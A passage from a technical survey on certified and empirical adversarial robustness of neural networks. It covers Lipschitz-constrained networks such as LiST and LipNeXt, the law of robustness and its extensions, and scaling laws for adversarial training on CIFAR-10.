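$$W_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $x=(0.3,\,0.9)$, the calculation runs as follows:

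1. The first layer gives $W_1x=(-0.424,\,0.849)$.
2. Sorting swaps the two values, which gives $(0.849,\,-0.424)$.
3. The second layer gives the scores $(0.849,\,0.424)$, so the network predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.424.
4. With $L=1$, the guaranteed radius is $0.424/\sqrt2=0.30$.

The certificate is exact in this case, because adding $(0.24,\,-0.18)$, which has length 0.30, makes both scores 0.636. In larger networks the certified radius is usually smaller than the distance to the boundary, because pooling shrinks some differences and the steepest direction changes between the input and the boundary.

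Computing the certificate takes a single run of the network, but software errors can invalidate it. The usual method for estimating a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an $L$ that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues also report a demonstration in which a flawed certifier declared a network robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images within an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although more images had adversarial examples within that radius than this figure allows.

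### The constraint leaves the boundary free

According to *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021), the common objection that 1-Lipschitz networks are less expressive holds for tasks where a network has to output particular values, but not for classification. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions or its adversarial examples.

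Béthune and colleagues also show how to build a 1-Lipschitz function for any decision boundary between two classes. Let $f(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Like the distances in Yang and colleagues' construction, $f$ can't change faster than $x$ moves, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 however jagged the boundary is. They tested this by fitting a 1-Lipschitz network to the outline of a Koch snowflake, which is almost a fractal. They also trained one to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

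The Lipschitz constraint limits the size of the margins but not where the decision boundary can lie. When the sign of a single score decides the class, a 1-Lipschitz score at $x$ can't be larger in absolute value than the distance from $x$ to the boundary. An attacker only needs to cross the boundary, so robustness depends on where training puts the boundary.

### The temperature of the loss

For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, the usual training loss is

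$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\tau\,y f(x)}\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, normally 1. An unconstrained network can make up for any $\tau$ by scaling its scores. A 1-Lipschitz network can't, so $\tau$ determines how much attention training pays to mistakes. Compare an image that is on the wrong side of the boundary by 0.2 with one that is on the right side by 0.2. With $\tau=1$, the loss pushes only 1.2 times as hard on the misclassified image. With $\tau=50$, it pushes about 22,000 times as hard.

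Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant affects its accuracy and robustness. For example, suppose nine positive examples lie at 0 on a line and one negative example lies at 0.4. A 1-Lipschitz score can fall by at most 0.4 between the two points.

| Temperature τ | Score at 0 | Score at 0.4 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.85 | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.255 | −0.145 | 100% | 0% |

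When the temperature $\tau$ is 1, the classifier with the lowest loss misclassifies the negative example and gives the nine positive ones a large margin. When $\tau$ is above about 7, the classifier with the lowest loss puts the boundary between the two groups. Both classifiers have the same Lipschitz constant.

As $\tau$ approaches zero, the loss comes to depend only on the average score in the right direction. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time even when the classes don't overlap. At very high temperatures, the training objective becomes maximum accuracy on the training data, and the network may overfit. The paper attributes part of these networks' reputation for poor accuracy to the default of $\tau=1$. With a well-chosen temperature, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 without residual connections,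 batch normalisation or dropout.

### LiST: choosing the constant by calibration

Multiplying a 1-Lipschitz network's scores by a temperature $\tau$ gives a network with a constant of at most $\tau$, so changing the temperature is equivalent to changing $L$. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses this to choose $L$ automatically, with calibration as the criterion. A calibrated network is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, for example. (*LiST* divides the scores by the temperature, so a high temperature in that paper corresponds to a low $L$.)

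After each pass through the training data, LiST finds the divisor $T$ for the scores that gives the best-calibrated confidence on held-out images, then replaces $L$ with $L/T$. This tightens the limit when the network is overconfident ($T > 1$) and loosens it when the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, starting values of $L$ between 0.01 and 10 all led to nearly the same constant, about 35.

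Rescaling a finished network changes only its confidence, whereas the limit during training affects what the network learns. The best correction for a network trained at $L=1$ was to multiply its scores by 1.85, yet among networks trained with a fixed limit, the best calibrated had $L=32$. The amount of data also matters. With only 1,000 training images, LiST settled on a constant of 5.2. Chiron and colleagues attribute this to a simpler task, but less data also justifies less confidence.

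### Lost accuracy and loose certificates

To see the downside of each limit, Chiron and colleagues also trained networks with fixed values of $L$. All the networks in the table are versions of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The attack is AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and the certificates are for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.14 |
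|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.0% | 0.3% | – |
| $L=1$ | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| $L=4$ | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| $L=16$ | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| $L=32$ | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| $L=128$ | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.0% | 61.9% | – |

At $L=1$, robust accuracy at a radius of 0.14 must lie between the certified 55.9% and the clean 63.1%, so the certificate is fairly tight. The main problem is the clean accuracy, which is 30 points below the standard network's, although some of that gap may come from other changes to the architecture.

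At $L=128$, clean accuracy is 4 points below the standard network's, but the certificate covers less than 1% of the images. The network is much more robust than this coverage suggests, since it kept 32.8% accuracy under attacks with more than three times the certified radius. With this $L$, a certificate for a radius of 0.14 requires a margin of about 26, but the network can resist attacks with a much smaller margin. The certified figure for LiST is less certain than the others because a second table in the paper gives 25.8% for the same dataset and settings.

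### LipNeXt: a 1-Lipschitz network with two billion parameters

A network can have $L=1$ without losing 30 points of accuracy. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports a 1-Lipschitz network with 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the standard ResNet-18 in the table. However, this network has 512 million parameters and was trained on additional synthetic images.

Earlier methods for keeping weights orthogonal required a lot of computation to train large networks. LipNeXt uses the modified optimiser described above. Each update is a small rotation, so the first few terms of a series approximate it well. The program corrects the accumulated errors once per pass through the data. Brau and colleagues caution that the guarantee also depends on the low-precision arithmetic that LipNeXt uses to save computation.

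Instead of ordinary convolutions, LipNeXt shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel in various directions and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. It uses shifts because Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution within one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and possibly flip its sign. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. The network also takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels instead of sorting, which raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

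The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet and LiResNet, two earlier networks with Lipschitz certificates. All radii are in the ℓ2 norm.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| | LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
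| | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% |
| | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| | LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | no | 18.8% | 14.2% |
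| | LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The gain of 8 points at a radius of 1 comes from comparing networks that differ about 40-fold in size. At the smaller radius on ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of BRONet trained with synthetic images. With about the same number of parameters, LipNeXt leads by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3 points on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The design helps somewhat at a given size, but its main advantage is making much larger networks practical.

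The Lipschitz constraint alone does not set the balance between accuracy and robustness. Hu and colleagues trained one set of ImageNet networks for the small radius and another for the large one. At two billion parameters, both kinds of network are 1-Lipschitz, but clean accuracy is 57.0% for the first and 41.0% for the second because they were trained to reach margins of different sizes.

These certificates don't cover the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, because that would require an ℓ2 radius about 12 times as large as 36/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy therefore can't be compared with the 73.7% that adversarial training has reached under ℓ∞ attacks.

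### Width, depth and data

To study the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 of ImageNet's classes, with an ℓ2 radius of 1.

| Layers | Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
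| 128 | 2,048 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

For a network with 32 layers and a width of 2,048, doubling the width or quadrupling the depth increases the number of parameters about fourfold. Doubling the width raised certified accuracy by 3.8 points, while quadrupling the depth raised it by 0.6. The advantage of width may be smaller, because in a separate comparison of networks with a billion parameters, the 128-layer network's certified accuracy is 28.9% instead of 26.8%. The best result in that comparison was 30.0%, with 32 layers.

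A larger network doesn't always have higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at radius 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. With synthetic images, the larger network reached 54.9% at radius 108/255.

### Transformers with a Lipschitz bound

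Standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so limiting a transformer's weights can bound its sensitivity only if its architecture also changes. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed layer normalisation and reduced the scale of the dot products in attention. They also replaced the usual sum of each block's input and output with a weighted average, because the sum can double the bound at every block. During training, they limited the norms of the weight matrices after each step.

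The transformers had 145 million parameters and were trained on internet text. Accuracy here is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. In the Lipschitz bounds, the size of a change is the largest root-mean-square change in any token's vector, so these bounds are not comparable with the ℓ2 bounds for images.

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
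| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| none (standard transformer) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The bound of 10 is a meaningful guarantee, but obtaining it with this method lowered accuracy from 39.4% to 21.2%. The bound of $10^{264}$ assumes the worst case at every layer, so it does not show that good predictions require such sensitivity. The network seems to operate far from that worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard transformer. Newhouse and colleagues could have lowered the bound to 1 by rescaling the final scores, but they wanted a small bound at every layer.

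Transformers can perform smaller tasks with a smaller Lipschitz bound. One with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than that of a larger published baseline, although that baseline may have been poorly tuned. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified as robust at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

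### Low gain alone is not the remedy

A smaller Lipschitz constant does not always make a network more accurate under attack. In Chiron and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under attack is 51.8% at $L=4$ and 47.5% at $L=1$. The network with $L=1$ keeps a larger share of its correct answers under attack (75% compared with 66%), but it is less accurate without an attack.

Lower gain can still help when accuracy stays the same. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small CIFAR-10 networks, each with about 45% clean accuracy. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other had a bound of 7,619. Under ℓ2 attacks, the network with the smaller bound lost accuracy more slowly as the attack budget grew. However, the networks were trained with different optimisers, and 45% is a low accuracy for CIFAR-10.

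Adversarial training gives a better balance of clean accuracy and robustness at the same norm and budget. Chiron and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 has almost the same clean accuracy as the network with $L=32$, but it classifies 61.9% of images correctly under attack, compared with 41.9%. It keeps 71% of its correct answers under attack, nearly the same share as the network with $L=1$, and its clean accuracy is 24 points higher. The Lipschitz networks can do somewhat better under attack when the loss also encourages a larger margin. LiST reached 53.0% this way, but its clean accuracy fell to 76.9%. Unlike the Lipschitz networks, the adversarially trained network has no certificate of robustness.

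A likely reason for the difference is that a global limit restricts the slope everywhere, including the gaps between classes, where Hein and Andriushchenko's ideal robust classifier would change sharply. Adversarial training discourages steep slopes only near the training images.

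## The law of robustness: how many parameters a smooth fit needs

The most accurate 1-Lipschitz networks have up to two billion parameters. Solving $n$ equations generally takes $n$ unknowns, so a model with about $n$ parameters can fit $n$ training examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that if the labels are noisy and the Lipschitz constant has to be small, the model needs about $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the dimension of the data.

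### The theorem

The training data are $n$ independent pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, with inputs in $d$ dimensions and labels between $-1$ and 1. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label given the input, which is also the mean squared error of the best possible predictor. For example, if the true labels are $\pm1$ and a random tenth of the recorded labels are wrong, $\sigma^2=1-0.8^2=0.36$.

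The model has $p$ adjustable parameters. The theorem states that, with high probability over the training data, every function $f$ that the model can express satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\kappa\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L\;\ge\;\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right).$$

Here $L$ is the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of $f$, and $\kappa>0$ is the amount by which the training error falls below the noise level. $\tilde\Omega$ means "at least of this order", ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Even the best predictor has an expected error of $\sigma^2$, so a model with a lower training error has memorised some of the noise.

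The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry. For every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and every $t\ge0$, this requires

$$\mathbb P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant of the distribution. In high dimensions, a smooth function therefore has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Gaussian noise has this property, and so do points spread evenly over a sphere, if their scale gives the inputs a typical length of 1. In this section, $L$ is therefore the change in output per typical input length.

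### Why a smooth function rarely fits random labels

The proof is easiest to follow if the labels are coin flips, $+1$ or $-1$, and the model has to fit all of them exactly. Let $c=1$.

1. Choose one function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ before drawing any data. Its mean is at least 1 away from either $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose it is $+1$. By isoperimetry, $f(x)=1$ for a random input with probability at most $2\exp(-d/(2L^2))$. For $d=40$ and $L=1$, this is about $4\times10^{-9}$. For $L=6.3$ the formula gives more than 1, so it rules nothing out.
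2. About half of the labels are $+1$, and the inputs are independent. The probability that $f$ fits all of these labels is therefore at most about $\exp(-nd/(4L^2))$.
3. Training chooses $f$ after seeing the data. If the model can express $N$ functions, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most $N$ times as large. This step is called the union bound.
4. A model with $p$ continuous parameters can express infinitely many functions. But if the parameters are bounded and the output changes smoothly with them, a fine grid of parameter values comes close enough to every function. With $m$ values per parameter, $N=m^p$.
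5. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless $p\ln m$ is at least about $nd/(4L^2)$, so $L$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

The full proof also covers approximate fits and labels that depend on the input. Let $z_i$, the noise in label $i$, be the difference between $y_i$ and its expected value given $x_i$. Bubeck and Sellke show that, with high probability, the training error can be below $\sigma^2-\kappa$ only if the average of $f(x_i)z_i$ is at least $\kappa/4$. If $f$ is smooth, $f(x_i)$ hardly varies, so positive and negative noise cancel and the average is close to zero.

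### From 50,000 to two million parameters

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If they vary in only 40 dimensions, a model with $p=n$ parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$. With $p=nd$, or two million parameters, this lower bound falls to order 1. The table also gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$ when all 3,072 colour values count as dimensions.

| Parameters | $d=40$ | $d=3{,}072$ |
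|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6.3 | 55 |
| 500,000 | 2.0 | 18 |
| 2 million | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| 154 million | 0.11 | 1.0 |

These numbers show how the bound scales, but the proof guarantees a much smaller minimum slope. With 1,000 grid values per parameter, the argument for coin-flip labels gives a minimum slope of 1.2 for $p=50{,}000$. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves a version of the general theorem with explicit constants, which he did not try to optimise. For $p=50{,}000$ and $c=1$, its lower bound on the slope is at most 0.006.

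The factor $\kappa/\sigma$ lowers the bound further when there is little noise. For a perfect fit, $\kappa=\sigma^2$, so the factor is $\sigma$. If 3.3% of labels in a two-class problem are wrong, $\sigma$ is about 0.36, which lowers the 6.3 to 2.3.

The law is close to the best possible, because a model with $n(d+1)$ parameters can achieve a smooth fit. Bubeck and Sellke build one by adding together small bumps, one at each training input, with height equal to the input's label. Each bump needs $d$ numbers for its position and one for its height, so the example of 50,000 points in 40 dimensions needs 2.05 million parameters. In high enough dimensions, random points on a sphere are at least 1 apart, so the slopes are of order 1. In the example, the closest pair would typically be about 0.66 apart, so bumps narrow enough not to overlap would have a slope of about 3.

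### Necessary but not sufficient

The law gives a minimum size for a smooth fit, but a model above that size isn't necessarily smooth. A large network can usually compute every function a smaller one can, including the steepest, and the theorem doesn't describe which function training will produce.

Bombari and colleagues (2023) found that whether a model becomes robust with more parameters depends on its type. Random-feature models, which train only the last layer on top of fixed random neurons, remained non-robust at every size by the paper's measure of sensitivity. A linear approximation to the training of a whole network became robust once it had about $nd$ parameters, provided that its activation function was even.

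### What the theorem assumes

The law requires label noise, because without it a small model might be able to fit the data perfectly with a smooth function. It also applies only when the model's training error is below the noise level, so stopping training earlier can avoid it. Bubeck and Sellke point out that Rice, Wong and Kolter had already found that early stopping helps in adversarial training.

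Isoperimetry is harder to check for photographs. Bubeck and Sellke allow a mixture of $k$ isoperimetric distributions, which could represent different kinds of image, and they cite a result that covers some curved surfaces within the space of images. On such surfaces, $d$ is the dimension of the surface and not the number of pixels. But their formal theorem also requires

$$n\kappa^2\ge10^4\,k\ln(8k/\delta),$$

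where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. With $k=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is about 50,800. Since $\kappa$ can't exceed 1, the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 are too few. Peter's version needs only 23,600, but this still requires $\kappa\ge0.69$, which in a two-class problem means that at least 22% of the labels are wrong.

The weights must be bounded because a single number with unlimited digits could encode a whole function. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that fits at least three quarters of the training labels by adjusting one very large parameter, while its Lipschitz constant is below a fixed multiple of $d^{3/2}$. For ordinary networks, the bound on the weights appears only inside a logarithm. According to Peter, Shmalo proved in July 2026 that two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations obey the law, up to a logarithmic factor, even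 with unbounded weights.

Depth also affects the bound through this logarithm. For a network with $D$ layers, the general bound is of order $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, which seems to favour deep networks over wide ones. This dependence on depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' norms stays moderate. A weight that a convolution uses in many places counts only once in $p$. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, improves the trade-off by at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size.

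Finally, the theorem measures changes in the ℓ2 norm. Bubeck and Sellke expect a similar law for ℓ∞ but do not prove one.

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, and called the comparison "highly speculative". On MNIST, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. MNIST has 60,000 images, so with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts a minimum of one to ten million parameters. This prediction overlaps with the range in the experiments and is much closer to it than the tens of thousands that one parameter per example would suggest.

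The comparison needs several further assumptions. The experiments measured accuracy on attacked test images under ℓ∞ changes, whereas the law concerns training error and the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. MNIST also has no known noise level, so Bubeck and Sellke tentatively set $\sigma^2$ to the fraction of test images that good non-robust models get wrong, which is a few per cent.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predicted that good robust models would need at least $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, compared with the $10^8$ to $10^9$ of robust networks at the time. They assumed 14 million images and an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 values in each image. However, a study they cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would lower the minimum to 560 million parameters, within the range of networks that already existed.

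Bubeck and Sellke give a reason to prefer a larger dimension. For isoperimetry, a $d$-dimensional sphere of radius $r$ behaves as though it had dimension $d/r^2$, so tightly clustered images with 40 dimensions and $r=0.2$ would count as having 1,000. Nobody has measured $r$ for ImageNet, and the estimate is too uncertain to show that robust models have failed for lack of parameters.

### Beyond isoperimetry

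*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the condition on the distribution of inputs. It proves that, for any inputs within a ball of radius 1 in any norm, fitting below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant of order at least $\sqrt{n/p}$. The factor of $\sqrt d$ disappears because a smooth function need not be nearly constant on an arbitrary distribution. In the worked case, this bound is of order 1 for 50,000 parameters, so it does not show that a smooth fit needs more parameters.

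Their second bound, of order $n^{1/d}$, applies to models with any number of parameters. As more points fill the same ball, they get closer together, so a model that fits neighbours with conflicting noisy labels must have a steep slope between them. The bound grows very slowly unless the dimension is small. With $d=40$ it is 1.3 for 50,000 examples, and it would take $10^{40}$ examples to reach 10.

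Wu and colleagues conclude that very large datasets can reduce robustness, and suggest using less data or adding extra input dimensions. This is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robust classification can require more data than accurate classification, because the two results concern different tasks. More examples help a learner estimate the true pattern, but they also add noisy labels, which increase the required slope only if the model memorises them. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for some distributions, any learner with a small Lipschitz constant needs exponentially many examples to predict well.

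Peter instead weakens the isoperimetry assumption but keeps the factor of $\sqrt d$. He shows that the law still holds if the probability of a large deviation falls more slowly than for Gaussian noise, as long as the number of parameters is not too large compared with $n$. He also extends the law to examples that depend on one another, such as those in a time series that forms a Markov chain.

### Classifiers and their decision boundaries

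The original theorem uses squared error, but most classifiers train with cross-entropy. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. For cross-entropy, the noise level is the conditional entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label remains once the input is known. With two classes and a tenth of the labels wrong at random, it is 0.33. This version also assumes that every label has some minimum probability for every input. It bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network's scores before the network converts them into probabilities.

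A bound on the scores still doesn't determine how far an input is from the decision boundary, because the scores have no fixed scale. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the boundary. For a finite set of classifiers, $p$ is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which plays the role of the parameter count. Under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the shape of the classes, they proved that a classifier that fits below the noise level has an average distance of at most order

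$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

as long as $d$ is large. This is the inverse of Bubeck and Sellke's bound, and again a distance of order 1 requires about $nd$ parameters. With $p=n=50{,}000$ and $d=40$, the formula gives 0.16 of the typical input length.

This version is more relevant to adversarial examples, and it also applies to transformers whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. But the average distance can be large even when a minority of images lie very close to the boundary. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that the average distance increased with network width.

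### Robust generalisation and the 2026 test on MNIST

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalisation, which concerns whether a model that withstands attacks on its training examples also withstands them on new ones. Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, claim to have solved this problem. They define the robust error as the squared error after the worst change of size up to $\rho$. Such a change moves the output by at most $L\rho$, so if the ordinary training error is at most $\sigma^2-\kappa$, the robust training error is at most

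$$\sigma^2-\kappa+2L\rho\sigma+L^2\rho^2.$$

The robust test error is at least $\sigma^2$, so the gap between the two is at least $\kappa-2L\rho\sigma-L^2\rho^2$. They then show that the robust loss at most doubles the complexity of a class of smooth functions, using a standard measure of how well the functions can fit random signs. This leads to Wu and colleagues' bound of order $n^{1/d}$.

The lower bound on the gap is informative only when $L\rho$ is small. With $\sigma=0.6$, $\kappa=0.1$ and $\rho=0.1$, it is positive only for $L$ below about 0.8. The result connects the law to robust generalisation for very smooth functions that fit noise, but it doesn't predict how a given network will perform on attacked test images.

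Mandal and colleagues also tested how sensitivity depends on $n$ and $p$. They trained convolutional networks with about 25,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 MNIST images, stopping when the test loss had not improved for ten passes through the data. They limited the outputs to between $-1$ and 1 and took the steepest slope between any two training images as a lower bound on $L$.

| | Exponent of $n$ | Exponent of $p$ |
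|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke's bound | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wu and colleagues' bound, $d=10$ | 0.1 | 0 |
| Measured slopes | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Using ten times as many images multiplied the measured slope by about 1.4, and using a hundred times as many parameters multiplied it by about 1.15. Mandal and colleagues conclude that MNIST follows Wu and colleagues' bound more closely. However, the fitted formula explains only 31% of the variation. Both laws also give only a minimum slope, so a large network that is steeper than necessary is consistent with both.

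The way they measured slopes may also explain the result. Since the outputs lie between $-1$ and 1, the slope between two images can be at most 2 divided by the distance between them. A network that fits its training labels confidently comes close to this limit for the nearest pair of images with different labels. The measured slope then depends mainly on the images and hardly at all on the number of parameters. Among $n$ random points in $d$ dimensions, the smallest distance shrinks as $n^{-2/d}$, which would give an exponent of 0.2 for $d=10$. The 95% confidence interval for the measured exponent, 0.105 to 0.212, includes this value.

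The experiment also added no label noise, though both laws require it. A better test would add a known amount of noise, train networks of different sizes until they fit the noisy labels, and search for the steepest slope around each image.

### Sensitivity from memorised labels

In the example with two measurements, a classifier became sensitive because it amplified a faint but informative pattern. The law of robustness describes sensitivity that arises regardless of the features. Suppose every image has robust features that identify its true class perfectly, but some of the training labels are wrong. A network that memorises those labels has to classify a mislabelled image of a dog differently from the dog images around it. If the network has too few parameters for the amount of data, it can do this only if its output changes steeply with the input.

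This sensitivity lowers the training error but doesn't help on new images, because the noise in their labels is independent of the noise in the training labels. High gain in a controller differs because it reduces real tracking error. The theorem covers only real noise. If $\sigma^2$ instead represented difficult examples, as in Bubeck and Sellke's reading of MNIST, the difference would be smaller, because learning those examples could improve accuracy.

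Standard networks also seem to be much more sensitive than the law requires. ResNet-56 has about 850,000 parameters, so $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for CIFAR-10 is about 1.5 with 40 effective dimensions and 13 with all 3,072. The ResNet-56 described earlier lost its whole margin within a distance of 0.07. For an image with a typical length of 27.7, that means a slope of at least 400 times the margin per image length, about 30 times the larger figure. The comparison is rough because it ignores the law's constants and rests on a single image, but the constants in the known proofs would only widen the difference. A shortage of parameters may contribute to such a network's vulnerability, but the law does not account for most of it.

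## What experiments show about scale and adversarial robustness

The law of robustness does not determine whether training a larger network makes it more robust. In experiments on this question, "scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the computation spent on adversarial training, or the computation spent on each answer. Results for one of these often don't apply to the others.

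### Scaling laws for adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They trained all the networks with TRADES, using the usual ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. This involved a ten-step attack on every training image, so each training step took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

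They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the test loss from the size of the network and the dataset. Their main formula is

$$\mathrm{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+q)^{v}}{D^{\gamma}}+E\,(1+q)^{u}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $q$ is the Fréchet inception distance of the synthetic images. This distance measures image quality by how far the images' statistics are from those of real images, and it is zero for a perfect match. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third remains however large both become, so the formula predicts that the loss will plateau. The formula also predicted the losses for two synthetic datasets that the researchers had left out of the fit.

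Training takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), or basic arithmetic steps. For a given amount of computation $C$, the predicted loss is lowest when $N$ is proportional to $C^{0.48}$ and $D$ to $C^{0.52}$. With four times the computation, the best choice is therefore to roughly double both the size of the network and the number of images. By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large for the computation used to train it, and a network less than a third of its size did better with the same amount.

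| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 record, 267 million parameters | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 79 million parameters | same computation as the 2023 record | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Largest network, 94 layers | more computation, 500 million training samples | 93.7% | 73.7% |

A later method has beaten the 73.7%. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in *VanillaBench*, which lists networks published up to 2024, has 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. It has the same 94-layer architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network, combined with MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after adversarial training to suppress small deviations of its internal features from their averages. The extra 1.6 points of robust accuracy came with almost no change in clean accuracy, so even a heavily trained robust network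 seems to have some sensitivity that can be removed with little effect on clean accuracy. The network's clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best standard network.

### The predicted plateau near 90%

The scaling law predicts that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about the same on the attacked images, and that a network would need roughly $10^{30}$ FLOPs to match them. That is about a billion times the computation used for their largest network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024.

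These figures are extrapolated far beyond the data, and the level of the plateau depends on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, which has no plateau. For one of the better synthetic datasets, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ FLOPs. The main formula predicts 0.61 for the same dataset and compute, and never predicts a loss below 0.56, so their predictions differ long before $10^{30}$ FLOPs. Both fits predict slow progress at practical compute budgets.

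In the main formula, image quality matters more than a very large increase in computation. Perfect images would lower the plateau in the loss from 0.56 to 0.48. With the existing images, a network trained with $10^{25}$ FLOPs would already be within 0.05 of the plateau, so more computation could lower its loss by at most 0.05.

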